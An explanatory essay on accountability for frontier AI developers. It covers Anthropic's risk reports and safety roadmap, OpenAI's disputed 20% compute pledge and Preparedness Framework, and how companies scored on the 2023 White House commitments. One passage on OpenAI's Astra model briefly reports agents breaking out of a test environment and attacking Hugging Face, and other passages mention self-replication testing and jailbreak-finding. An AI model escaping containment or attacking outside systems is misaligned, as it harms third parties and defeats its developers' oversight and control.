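# Transparency commitments and shared objectives as ways of holding AI developers to account

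## What does it mean to hold an AI developer to its word?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often say publicly how they intend to behave. They publish safety plans, sign commitments at a government's request, and occasionally adopt a common rule with their competitors. No law required most of these statements when the companies made them, but outsiders can still compare what a company does with what it said it would do.

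The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 contains one such promise: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Anthropic makes the Claude models, and the policy is its safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. A risk report is the company's own account of the risks its models pose and the safeguards in place. Anthropic's must cover every model it has released and some that only its own staff use, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

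Someone with no ties to Anthropic can use published dates to check whether it keeps this promise on time. The version history on Anthropic's website dates the requirement to 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, dates the second report to 14 August, less than six months later. A third is due by the middle of February 2027.

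The content is much harder to judge. In its 186-page August report, Anthropic rates the risk from AI that automates research as low. A reader cannot tell from the report whether the rating is right or whether the company left out something that would change it. The reader would need evidence from inside the company, or the word of somebody trustworthy who had seen it. It would also help to know what a good report from a comparable company looks like. If the report turned out to be poor, somebody would also need a way to make that matter to Anthropic.

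### Goals, promises and duties

People use "commitment" for statements of very different strength. A published goal is a weak commitment, because the company states an aim without promising to reach it. Anthropic lists such goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and its policy describes them as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". One goal, set in February 2026, concerned jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, expressed "moderate confidence", and reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had finished on 6 October 2026. Failure would mainly have harmed its reputation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company says falling short would "reflect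 poorly" on it.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something that the law didn't require when the promise was made. In July 2023, for example, seven companies promised the White House to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up a model. A company could fully keep that promise without publishing anything about it.

A transparency commitment closes that gap, at least in principle. It is a developer's voluntary promise to publish specified information about its models or conduct, or to show it to named outsiders. Anthropic's sentence about risk reports is one example. In a more private arrangement, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a centre in the US Commerce Department evaluate early versions of their models before release, as reported in GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

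Several competing developers have a shared objective when they adopt the same goal, rule or limit. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). All six have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

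A company cannot choose whether to take on a legal duty. California's Assembly Bill 2013, one of the laws that *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses, requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data.

In practice, a goal and a commitment can be hard to tell apart. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make good arguments for safety and then decides for itself which arguments are good, so that the policy holds only "soft commits and aspirational goals". The complaint has some merit. Anthropic's board can also change the policy, after consulting an independent trust that has a role in the company's governance. But the company does promise to publish any new version by the day it takes effect and to log the differences, so outsiders can at least see when a promise is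 weakened, even if they can't prevent it.

### Accountability

"Accountability" is an even looser word than "commitment". Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" before giving it a narrow meaning that many later writers have used. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

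Bovens had the public bodies of the European Union in mind, and his scheme fits a private company less easily because a company does not answer to a parliament as a minister does. Two features make it easier to apply. First, the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, so a company's own promise can be enough to start the relationship. Second, the consequences can be as informal as the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and they need not come from the forum itself. For example, an audit office that uncovers waste usually cannot punish anybody and leaves that to parliament.

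He insists, though, that some consequence must be possible, even if no one ever imposes it. For him, that possibility separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information", and is one reason he does not count transparency as accountability. A company can put a long document on its website without any particular body having the job of reading it or the standing to ask about what is missing. Published information is often necessary for accountability, but publishing it does not by itself create an accountability relationship.

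In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that during the first year of its policy it had finished a round of model evaluations three days past the three-month interval the policy allowed. It judged that this and a few similar lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that its teams would not rush the tests. The reasoning may well be sound, and few companies voluntarily disclose a three-day delay. But Anthropic wrote the rule, reported the breach, judged how serious it was and then relaxed the rule, with no other party involved.

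The first risk report, from February 2026, went differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the reviewers did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly. METR asked questions and passed judgement from outside the company, and the company responded, so most of what Bovens asks for was present, although the consequences were mild.

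### From a statement to a consequence

Holding an AI developer to its word requires a stated standard, disclosure of what the company did, a check on that disclosure, a comparison with other companies or earlier years, and a consequence that depends on the result.

People need to see a standard before they can judge a developer's conduct against it. In September 2026 a group of advocacy organisations asked the White House to release the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to the process being confidential. As long as the framework stays secret, the public cannot know what it means for a model to have gone through the review.

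A developer can also change its public standard. Anthropic has a capability threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, at which it says models need stronger safeguards. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but since May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better. Even if it does, whether the models have reached the threshold depends on which version of the policy is used.

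If a company does not disclose what it has done, outsiders cannot tell whether it kept a promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scores companies on their 2023 promises. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each. A zero means that they did not find sufficient evidence. The company may still have done the work without disclosing it, and most of the promises did not commit it to publishing anything.

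Even full disclosure leaves the public relying on the company's own account of its behaviour until someone else checks it. The August 2026 risk report rated the danger from automated research as low, and the company said that its research had sped up significantly but had not doubled in pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low. METR, which had seen a private version of the report and much other internal data, also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the published report would have had little basis for that second judgement.

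Comparison is easier to overlook. Without it, an outsider can't tell whether 186 pages is generous or ordinary, and a company that publishes nothing attracts less criticism than one that publishes something imperfect. The best-known remedy is a published index that scores each company on a set of indicators. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers on 100 indicators since 2023. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites its finding that the average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, which no single company's documents would have shown. However, Wang and colleagues remark that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish, so if nobody checks the disclosures, a company may raise its score as much by writing well as by behaving well.

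The last step is to attach consequences to a broken promise. When the White House announced the 2023 promises, the privacy group EPIC observed in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement gave no method of holding the companies to them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine agreed that there were no enforcement terms, but noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that US consumer protection law might reach a company that broke a public promise. Without consequences, a company can sign, take the credit and change nothing, and the other four steps only document its failure.

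### Why outsiders depend on what companies disclose

Outsiders can test a released AI model without asking the developer, by using it and recording how it behaves. But they cannot see how the developer trained it, what the company's staff do with unreleased models, or whether the safeguards around those models are switched on.

Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers, had left a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. The Next Web put the number of contractor conversations without the bioweapon filters at 133 million. Outsiders learned of the gap because Anthropic reported it, and it is hard to see how a customer or a regulator would have found out otherwise.

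Giving a trusted reviewer access solves part of the problem. In the autumn of 2026, METR used extensive internal data to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a respectable reason on both safety and commercial grounds. Readers must still take METR's word instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but it is much weaker than letting readers see the evidence themselves.

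### Who uses the information

Governments want early warning of dangerous capabilities, and can make a promise legally binding if they decide that promises are not enough. Auditors and evaluators such as METR work from private evidence under terms they negotiate with the company, while academic researchers mostly rely on public information. Customers tend to need more basic facts, such as which uses of a product its developer considers unsafe.

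Staff are unusually well placed to hold a developer to its word. Anthropic promises to give the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, who can compare it with the public version to see what was left out. It also lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Reporting is still difficult for them because they depend on the company for their living.

Investors have recently become important readers of AI developers' statements, because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks to them and can be liable for misleading statements. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said in the technical document for its newest released model that this model did not meet the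 threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the technical document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Someone who read only the technical document would have had quite a different impression.

Competitors also read a developer's disclosures, which complicates accountability. Anthropic has made some of its promises conditional on what competitors do, and argues that visible proof of safety work by each company may help prevent a race in which all of them cut corners. This requires competitors to see and believe one another's disclosures, but Anthropic said it made its redactions because it feared helping those same competitors.

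The main dates up to December 2026 are these:

- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **October 2023:** Researchers publish the first Foundation Model Transparency Index.
- **May 2024:** Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
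- **September 2025:** California enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic rewrites its policy and introduces regular risk reports.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House.
- **December 2026:** The same six agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month.

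## What makes a published goal or promise checkable?

An outsider can hold a company to its word only if the wording makes clear what would count as breaking it. When one company makes a promise on its own, a checkable version answers these questions:

- Who has to act?
- What do they have to do?
- Which models does the promise cover, and do they include models that only staff use?
- What amount, or what level of capability, matters?
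- When does the promise fall due?
- What evidence will the company show, and to whom?
- Who can change the promise, and do they have to announce the change?

Anthropic's promise of regular risk reports is checkable in nearly every respect, and the reports themselves are the evidence of whether it was kept. But the promise doesn't specify how good a report has to be.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of safety goals, Anthropic also aims to finish a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The date is clear, but a strong majority might mean 60% or 90%, and some items are surely much harder than others. Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers, and gives the full version to its full-time employees, its board and the independent trust that helps govern it. The people best placed to check security promises may therefore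 all be insiders.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Compute means computing power, in practice specialised chips and time on them. People were soon arguing about what the pledge meant, even though it included a number and a period and so looked more precise than most.

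People could first disagree about the denominator in OpenAI's pledge. "Secured to date" limits it to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, used the same denominator that month in AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). But a casual reader could take the pledge to mean a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would ever have, which is a much bigger promise for a fast-growing company.

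OpenAI's promise was also unclear about timing. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether the company meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the computing power coming in the last year.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the company's total capacity doubled every year after that. Over four years, that total capacity would do 1,500 units of work.

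| Reading of the pledge | Units due in year one | Units due over four years | Share of all work over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of current capacity, every year | 20 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of July 2023 capacity, every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of July 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading requires fifteen times as much computing as the least generous. Someone checking after a year would expect anywhere from 1 to 20 units.

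What counts as using the computing power also matters. The announcement's opening summary mentioned the new team and the 20% in one sentence, and many readers assumed the team would get the computing power. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. It also said this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

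In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said it got far less through the company's quarterly budgets, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

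That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing power it was actually devoting to safety (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it continued to uphold its promise (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). It said it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company, but gave no figure for what it had used. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" in a post reproduced by NDTV (*OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*).

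OpenAI is right that the 2023 text did not reserve the computing power for one team, but the 2024 wording widened the purpose. Making ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests counts as a "safety effort", whereas in 2023 OpenAI described such work as additional to its research on superintelligence. Altman's version also left out the four-year period and the words "secured to date". Leaving out those words makes the promise sound larger.

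Kahn's sources make a strong case that OpenAI did not treat the pledge as the team had expected. They don't prove that OpenAI broke it, because under the last interpretation in the table, most of the computing power would not be due until the year ending in July 2027. OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by specifying a number of chip-hours, setting a minimum for each year, defining which research counted and promising to publish a running total. If the number of chips was a trade secret, an accountant could have confirmed the percentage without publishing the total.

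### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a more elaborate kind of promise. The company says that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, then it will put certain safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes the usual procedure in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. In simplified form it goes like this:

1. The company works out with experts how a disaster might come about, for example how a novice could use a model to make a biological weapon.
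2. It writes down the level of ability that would make this risk intolerable without safeguards. This is the capability threshold.
3. It tests each new model. The cheapest method is to compare the model with an older one that the company already considers safe. If that doesn't settle the matter, testers check whether the model removes a bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. They may then simulate much of the attack, with and without the model's help, and measure how much more often people succeed with it.
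4. The company decides whether the model has reached the threshold.
5. If it has, the company applies the safeguards. Some frameworks list these in advance, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

Outsiders can read the threshold, but the company runs or commissions the tests and interprets the results. A framework can therefore be quite specific about step two and still leave the company a lot of discretion at steps four and five.

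The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The previous version had four levels. The review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* says that the two lowest may have had no practical function, but that removing them is a loss because they gave readers a scale for judging how dangerous each model was.

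OpenAI acted on such a promise in August 2026 with its model Astra. After a few days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to run a warning system, but a framework should state how much doubt is enough to trigger a warning.

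According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for work involving Astra and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. If an alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Many Astra workloads stayed on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks for a different reason, a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

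The restrictions did not slow all of OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while a 17.2% rise in allocation to other models offset about 85% of that drop. A promise about one model's capabilities may therefore do little to limit a company's overall training. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, at the start of September.

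OpenAI announced the threshold decision promptly and described the safeguards in some detail, so an outsider can check the order of events but not whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a stronger standard for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

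Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its own wording. In its roadmap, it says it will apply protections "at least as strong as our current ASL-3 protections" to a wider set of uses if it determines that a model could significantly help expert-backed teams to make biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. The ASL-3 protections include filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security against theft of the model weights. Readers know roughly what this package contains, so they can compare later protections against it. But Anthropic promises only to keep up the rigour of its protections, adding that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

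Since February 2026, Anthropic has also separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the more ambitious industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Readers therefore have to check which part of the document a safeguard appears in before treating it as a promise. The February rewrite also ended the company's earlier pledge to pause unilaterally.

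Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. For models that could speed up AI research, the company extended the review to large-scale internal use. This covers a risk from internal use that a rule about public release would miss, but Google still reviews its own argument.

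All three companies have rewritten their frameworks since first publishing them, so the rules for amendment matter nearly as much as the thresholds. Anthropic logs the differences between versions. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a section on how the company approves changes. The document explains how OpenAI's practices fit California's law and a European code of practice, and describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Three months later, after the Astra decision, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework as well. An outsider who wants to judge a model released in September 2026 therefore needs to keep a copy of the text that applied at the time.

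### Goals that a company grades itself

Anthropic adopted the Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026 because it wanted some of the pressure of a promise without the risk of having to break one. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company had hoped its earlier policy would act as a "forcing function", making staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and the roadmap is meant to keep that effect. Many of its goals need several departments to work together, and a public deadline gives them a reason to do so. Anthropic also hopes other developers will publish similar goals.

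Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive, preserves the original wording of each former goal along with its target date and outcome.

| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March |
| Choose and begin one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Plan a prototype of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved" in substance |
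| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks as well as paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal has the best published evidence. Anthropic gave its automated system the same eight questions it had given outsiders and tried them on three generations of its biological weapons filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system matched the best human submission once and beat it 23 times. It took a day or two, while the outsiders had weeks or months. The result is impressive, but the published comparison covers only biological weapons, and the original goal also mentioned chemical ones. The test Anthropic had set was whether the findings were more substantial overall, and Anthropic itself judged that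 they were.

Anthropic did less well on its constitution goal. It had planned regular checks on whether a sample of its training data agreed with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. It tried these checks, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing them routinely. It also tested its arguments about alignment, but "not as extensively as we had intended". Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal and said that it was reconsidering which alignment goals would be useful. Calling the goal "retired" plays down the fact that the company met it only in part, though dropping a check that finds nothing may well be a good use of staff time.

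Other entries show how a goal can change. Ten days before the first phase of the secure research environment was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to concentrate on more urgent security work. In October it reported building a prototype and an inventory of the controls it would need, but said it had not focused on matching physical security. The archive lists the work as completed on 30 September. The data report was on time, but it was internal, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it is comprehensive. Anthropic then had six weeks to set a follow-up goal or announce that it would not, and it chose the latter. Similarly, one current goal is for Anthropic to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

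The best argument for publishing a goal with a stated level of confidence is that a company writing a rule years ahead doesn't know which safeguards will matter. If it promises too much, it may spend effort on the wrong thing to comply, or drop the promise later and make people trust its next one less. Stating its confidence in a goal can be more honest. Anthropic was "highly confident" about writing the data report and choosing the security projects, and did both. It had moderate confidence in the jailbreak goal, and was highly confident about some parts of the constitution goal and moderately confident about others. Six goals are too few to tell whether Anthropic judges its prospects well, but if it keeps publishing these estimates, outsiders will eventually be able to find out.

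Anthropic faces few consequences for missing a goal, and it can postpone or retire one at any time. It says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't carry them out, but only Anthropic knows its reasons. The blogger thezvi concludes that the company now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about decisions to release models, and sees nothing in the roadmap that seems likely to bind it much. Even so, thezvi counts maintaining the roadmap among the most important soft commitments, along with the risk reports and the requirement that senior executives, the board and the trust approve big advances in capability.

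The objection is correct for release decisions, where a company faces strong commercial pressure and an aspiration is a poor substitute for a rule. It is less convincing for research projects whose success nobody can guarantee. For those projects, anyone can use the archive to compare the original wording with the result, which would not have been possible with a vague promise to "invest in security."

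### Goals for what AI will be able to do

Some published goals concern capability. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. "We may totally fail at this goal," he said, but he thought being open about it was in the public interest, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

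On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. In the same post, it defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reported that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. It also reported that the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and that experiments per researcher had reached a record.

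These figures show heavy use, which is related to competence but isn't the same thing. OpenAI noted that the computing power available for experiments had also grown. The post also reports that agents became more successful at tasks of several lengths between January and July, but over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed had needed at least one human intervention. An intern also needs help, so this is compatible with OpenAI's definition. But the definition sets no success rate and no limit on the amount of help, so a system that finished a third of its tasks and one that finished nearly all of them could both qualify.

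Later measurements don't settle the question either. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents could independently complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the tasks that involved writing complex code for running models. Whether that record would be acceptable for an intern depends on the job.

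Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade itself. The only other judgement comes from Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, who told The Information's reporter Palazzolo that he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. His opinion carries some weight because he has presumably worked with both, but a blind comparison by researchers outside OpenAI would be stronger evidence.

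The March 2028 goal has the same problem with higher stakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying in 2025 that the company would aim for a true automated researcher and "define what that means". Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Whether OpenAI has succeeded will depend on how much less supervision the system needs, and compared with what. The company could make the goal checkable by publishing the tasks, the required success rate and the permitted amount of help well before the deadline, and by letting an outside group grade the results.

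OpenAI also has mixed incentives. Reaching the goal would please customers and investors, but AI that improves itself is one of the three areas its safety framework tracks, so the same progress could oblige it to add safeguards. If the company can define the milestone loosely when claiming success and strictly when deciding whether safeguards are required, it can take credit for the progress without adding them. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, has argued that the safety frameworks should become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, governments and international bodies. That would at least reduce the company's control over which definition applies.

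### Promises that nobody wrote down

In its early years Anthropic gave many people the impression that it would not push AI capabilities forward, and its conduct and writing provided some basis for this. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and had begun to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic was describing what it had done and made no promise there about later models. But some people left conversations with the company believing it had committed not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier.

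The disagreement became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as better than its rivals on many tests. It resumed that June with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Critics felt that Anthropic had broken its promise. Others pointed out that "meaningfully" could mean many things, and that Anthropic might have seen each release as a small advance on existing models. One critic replied that the company should then get no credit for restraint until it explained what it meant.

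Without a text, nobody can say whether the undertaking covered training a model or only releasing it, how large an advance would have broken it, how long it was meant to last, or whether the person who gave the assurance could bind the company. The safety policy that Anthropic did publish used a different test, based on the harm a model could do regardless of what competitors' models could do. Anthropic therefore could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous rival. The policy allowed it to release the most capable model in the world if the safeguards were adequate.

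One outsider eventually asked Anthropic directly whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said that it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at its release. The answer was clear but came afterward, too late for anyone who had decided to work for or support the company because they believed it had such a policy.

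## Have companies kept the promises they made jointly?

A joint commitment has a written text that several companies sign, so anyone can hold each of them to the same words. Nobody wrote down what Anthropic was supposed to have promised about the frontier, so people could argue about it for years. AI developers have signed three big joint commitments: at the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. The G7 countries have also written a code of conduct, which companies can report on but do not sign.

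### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight promises:

1. Get staff and outside experts to attack new models in search of dangers, a practice called red-teaming.
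2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Mark AI-made sound and images, for example with a watermark, so that people can recognise them.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what people should not use them for.
7. Do research on harms to society, such as bias and threats to privacy.
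8. Support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help the public to understand and benefit from the technology.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any model then on the market, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Taken literally, it did not cover a company's next model if that model only equalled GPT-4. In September, the White House redefined the covered models as those more powerful than the company's own best model.

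The White House appointed nobody to check on the companies, and only the sixth promise required them to publish anything. A year later, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies for the project AI Lab Watch, reviewed the promises for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He thought most companies were technically keeping most of them, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for instance, paid outsiders to report bugs but not jailbreaks. OpenAI's scheme did not cover problems with its models at all. He said the wording was so loose that even a scheme with many such gaps "arguably complies with the commitment".

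Stein-Perlman also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, an ability that might come before self-replication. That is reasonable to test, but it isn't the self-replication testing Meta agreed to.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the promises

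Wang and colleagues made the most complete check. They covered all sixteen companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on each of the 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

For example, the researchers scored the red-teaming promise on three indicators: whether a company's staff test its models, whether outsiders do, and whether the tests cover the risks listed in the promise. Those risks are biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the effects of connecting a model to tools and physical systems, self-replication, and harms to society such as bias. Amazon had described several rounds of testing for safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but the researchers found nothing from it about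 self-replication or tools, so they gave it a 0 for coverage. It also got a 1 for testing by its own staff and a 0 for testing by outsiders, so it scored 33% on this promise. Across all eight promises, it earned 20 out of 30 points, or 67%.

Anthropic got a 1 for coverage because, according to Wang and colleagues, it had described tests concerning national security, weapons, and trust and safety. That description doesn't mention self-replication or tools either. Elsewhere they record that Anthropic evaluated its models for "autonomous replication", so the point may be deserved. But it's hard to apply one standard across 480 decisions, and a few points either way shouldn't change anyone's opinion of a company.

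OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The average, according to the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings, was 52%. The promises differed at least as much as the companies did:

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
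| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders' reports | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Companies that made no sound or images received full credit for marking them. Anthropic got four points this way, and without those indicators it would have scored 77% instead of 80%. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84% for marking, which is still the best result in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study with these same highest and lowest results as evidence that companies kept earlier promises inconsistently. It describes their "highest commitment" as being to measures such as watermarking, although some of that apparent commitment came from companies with nothing to watermark.

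Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero means only that public evidence was lacking, and companies have a reasonable motive for withholding security details that could help thieves. Some of the eleven hardly develop models at all. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points, so companies could safely disclose something. The 17% is strong evidence that companies disclosed little about their security, but only weak evidence that they neglected it.

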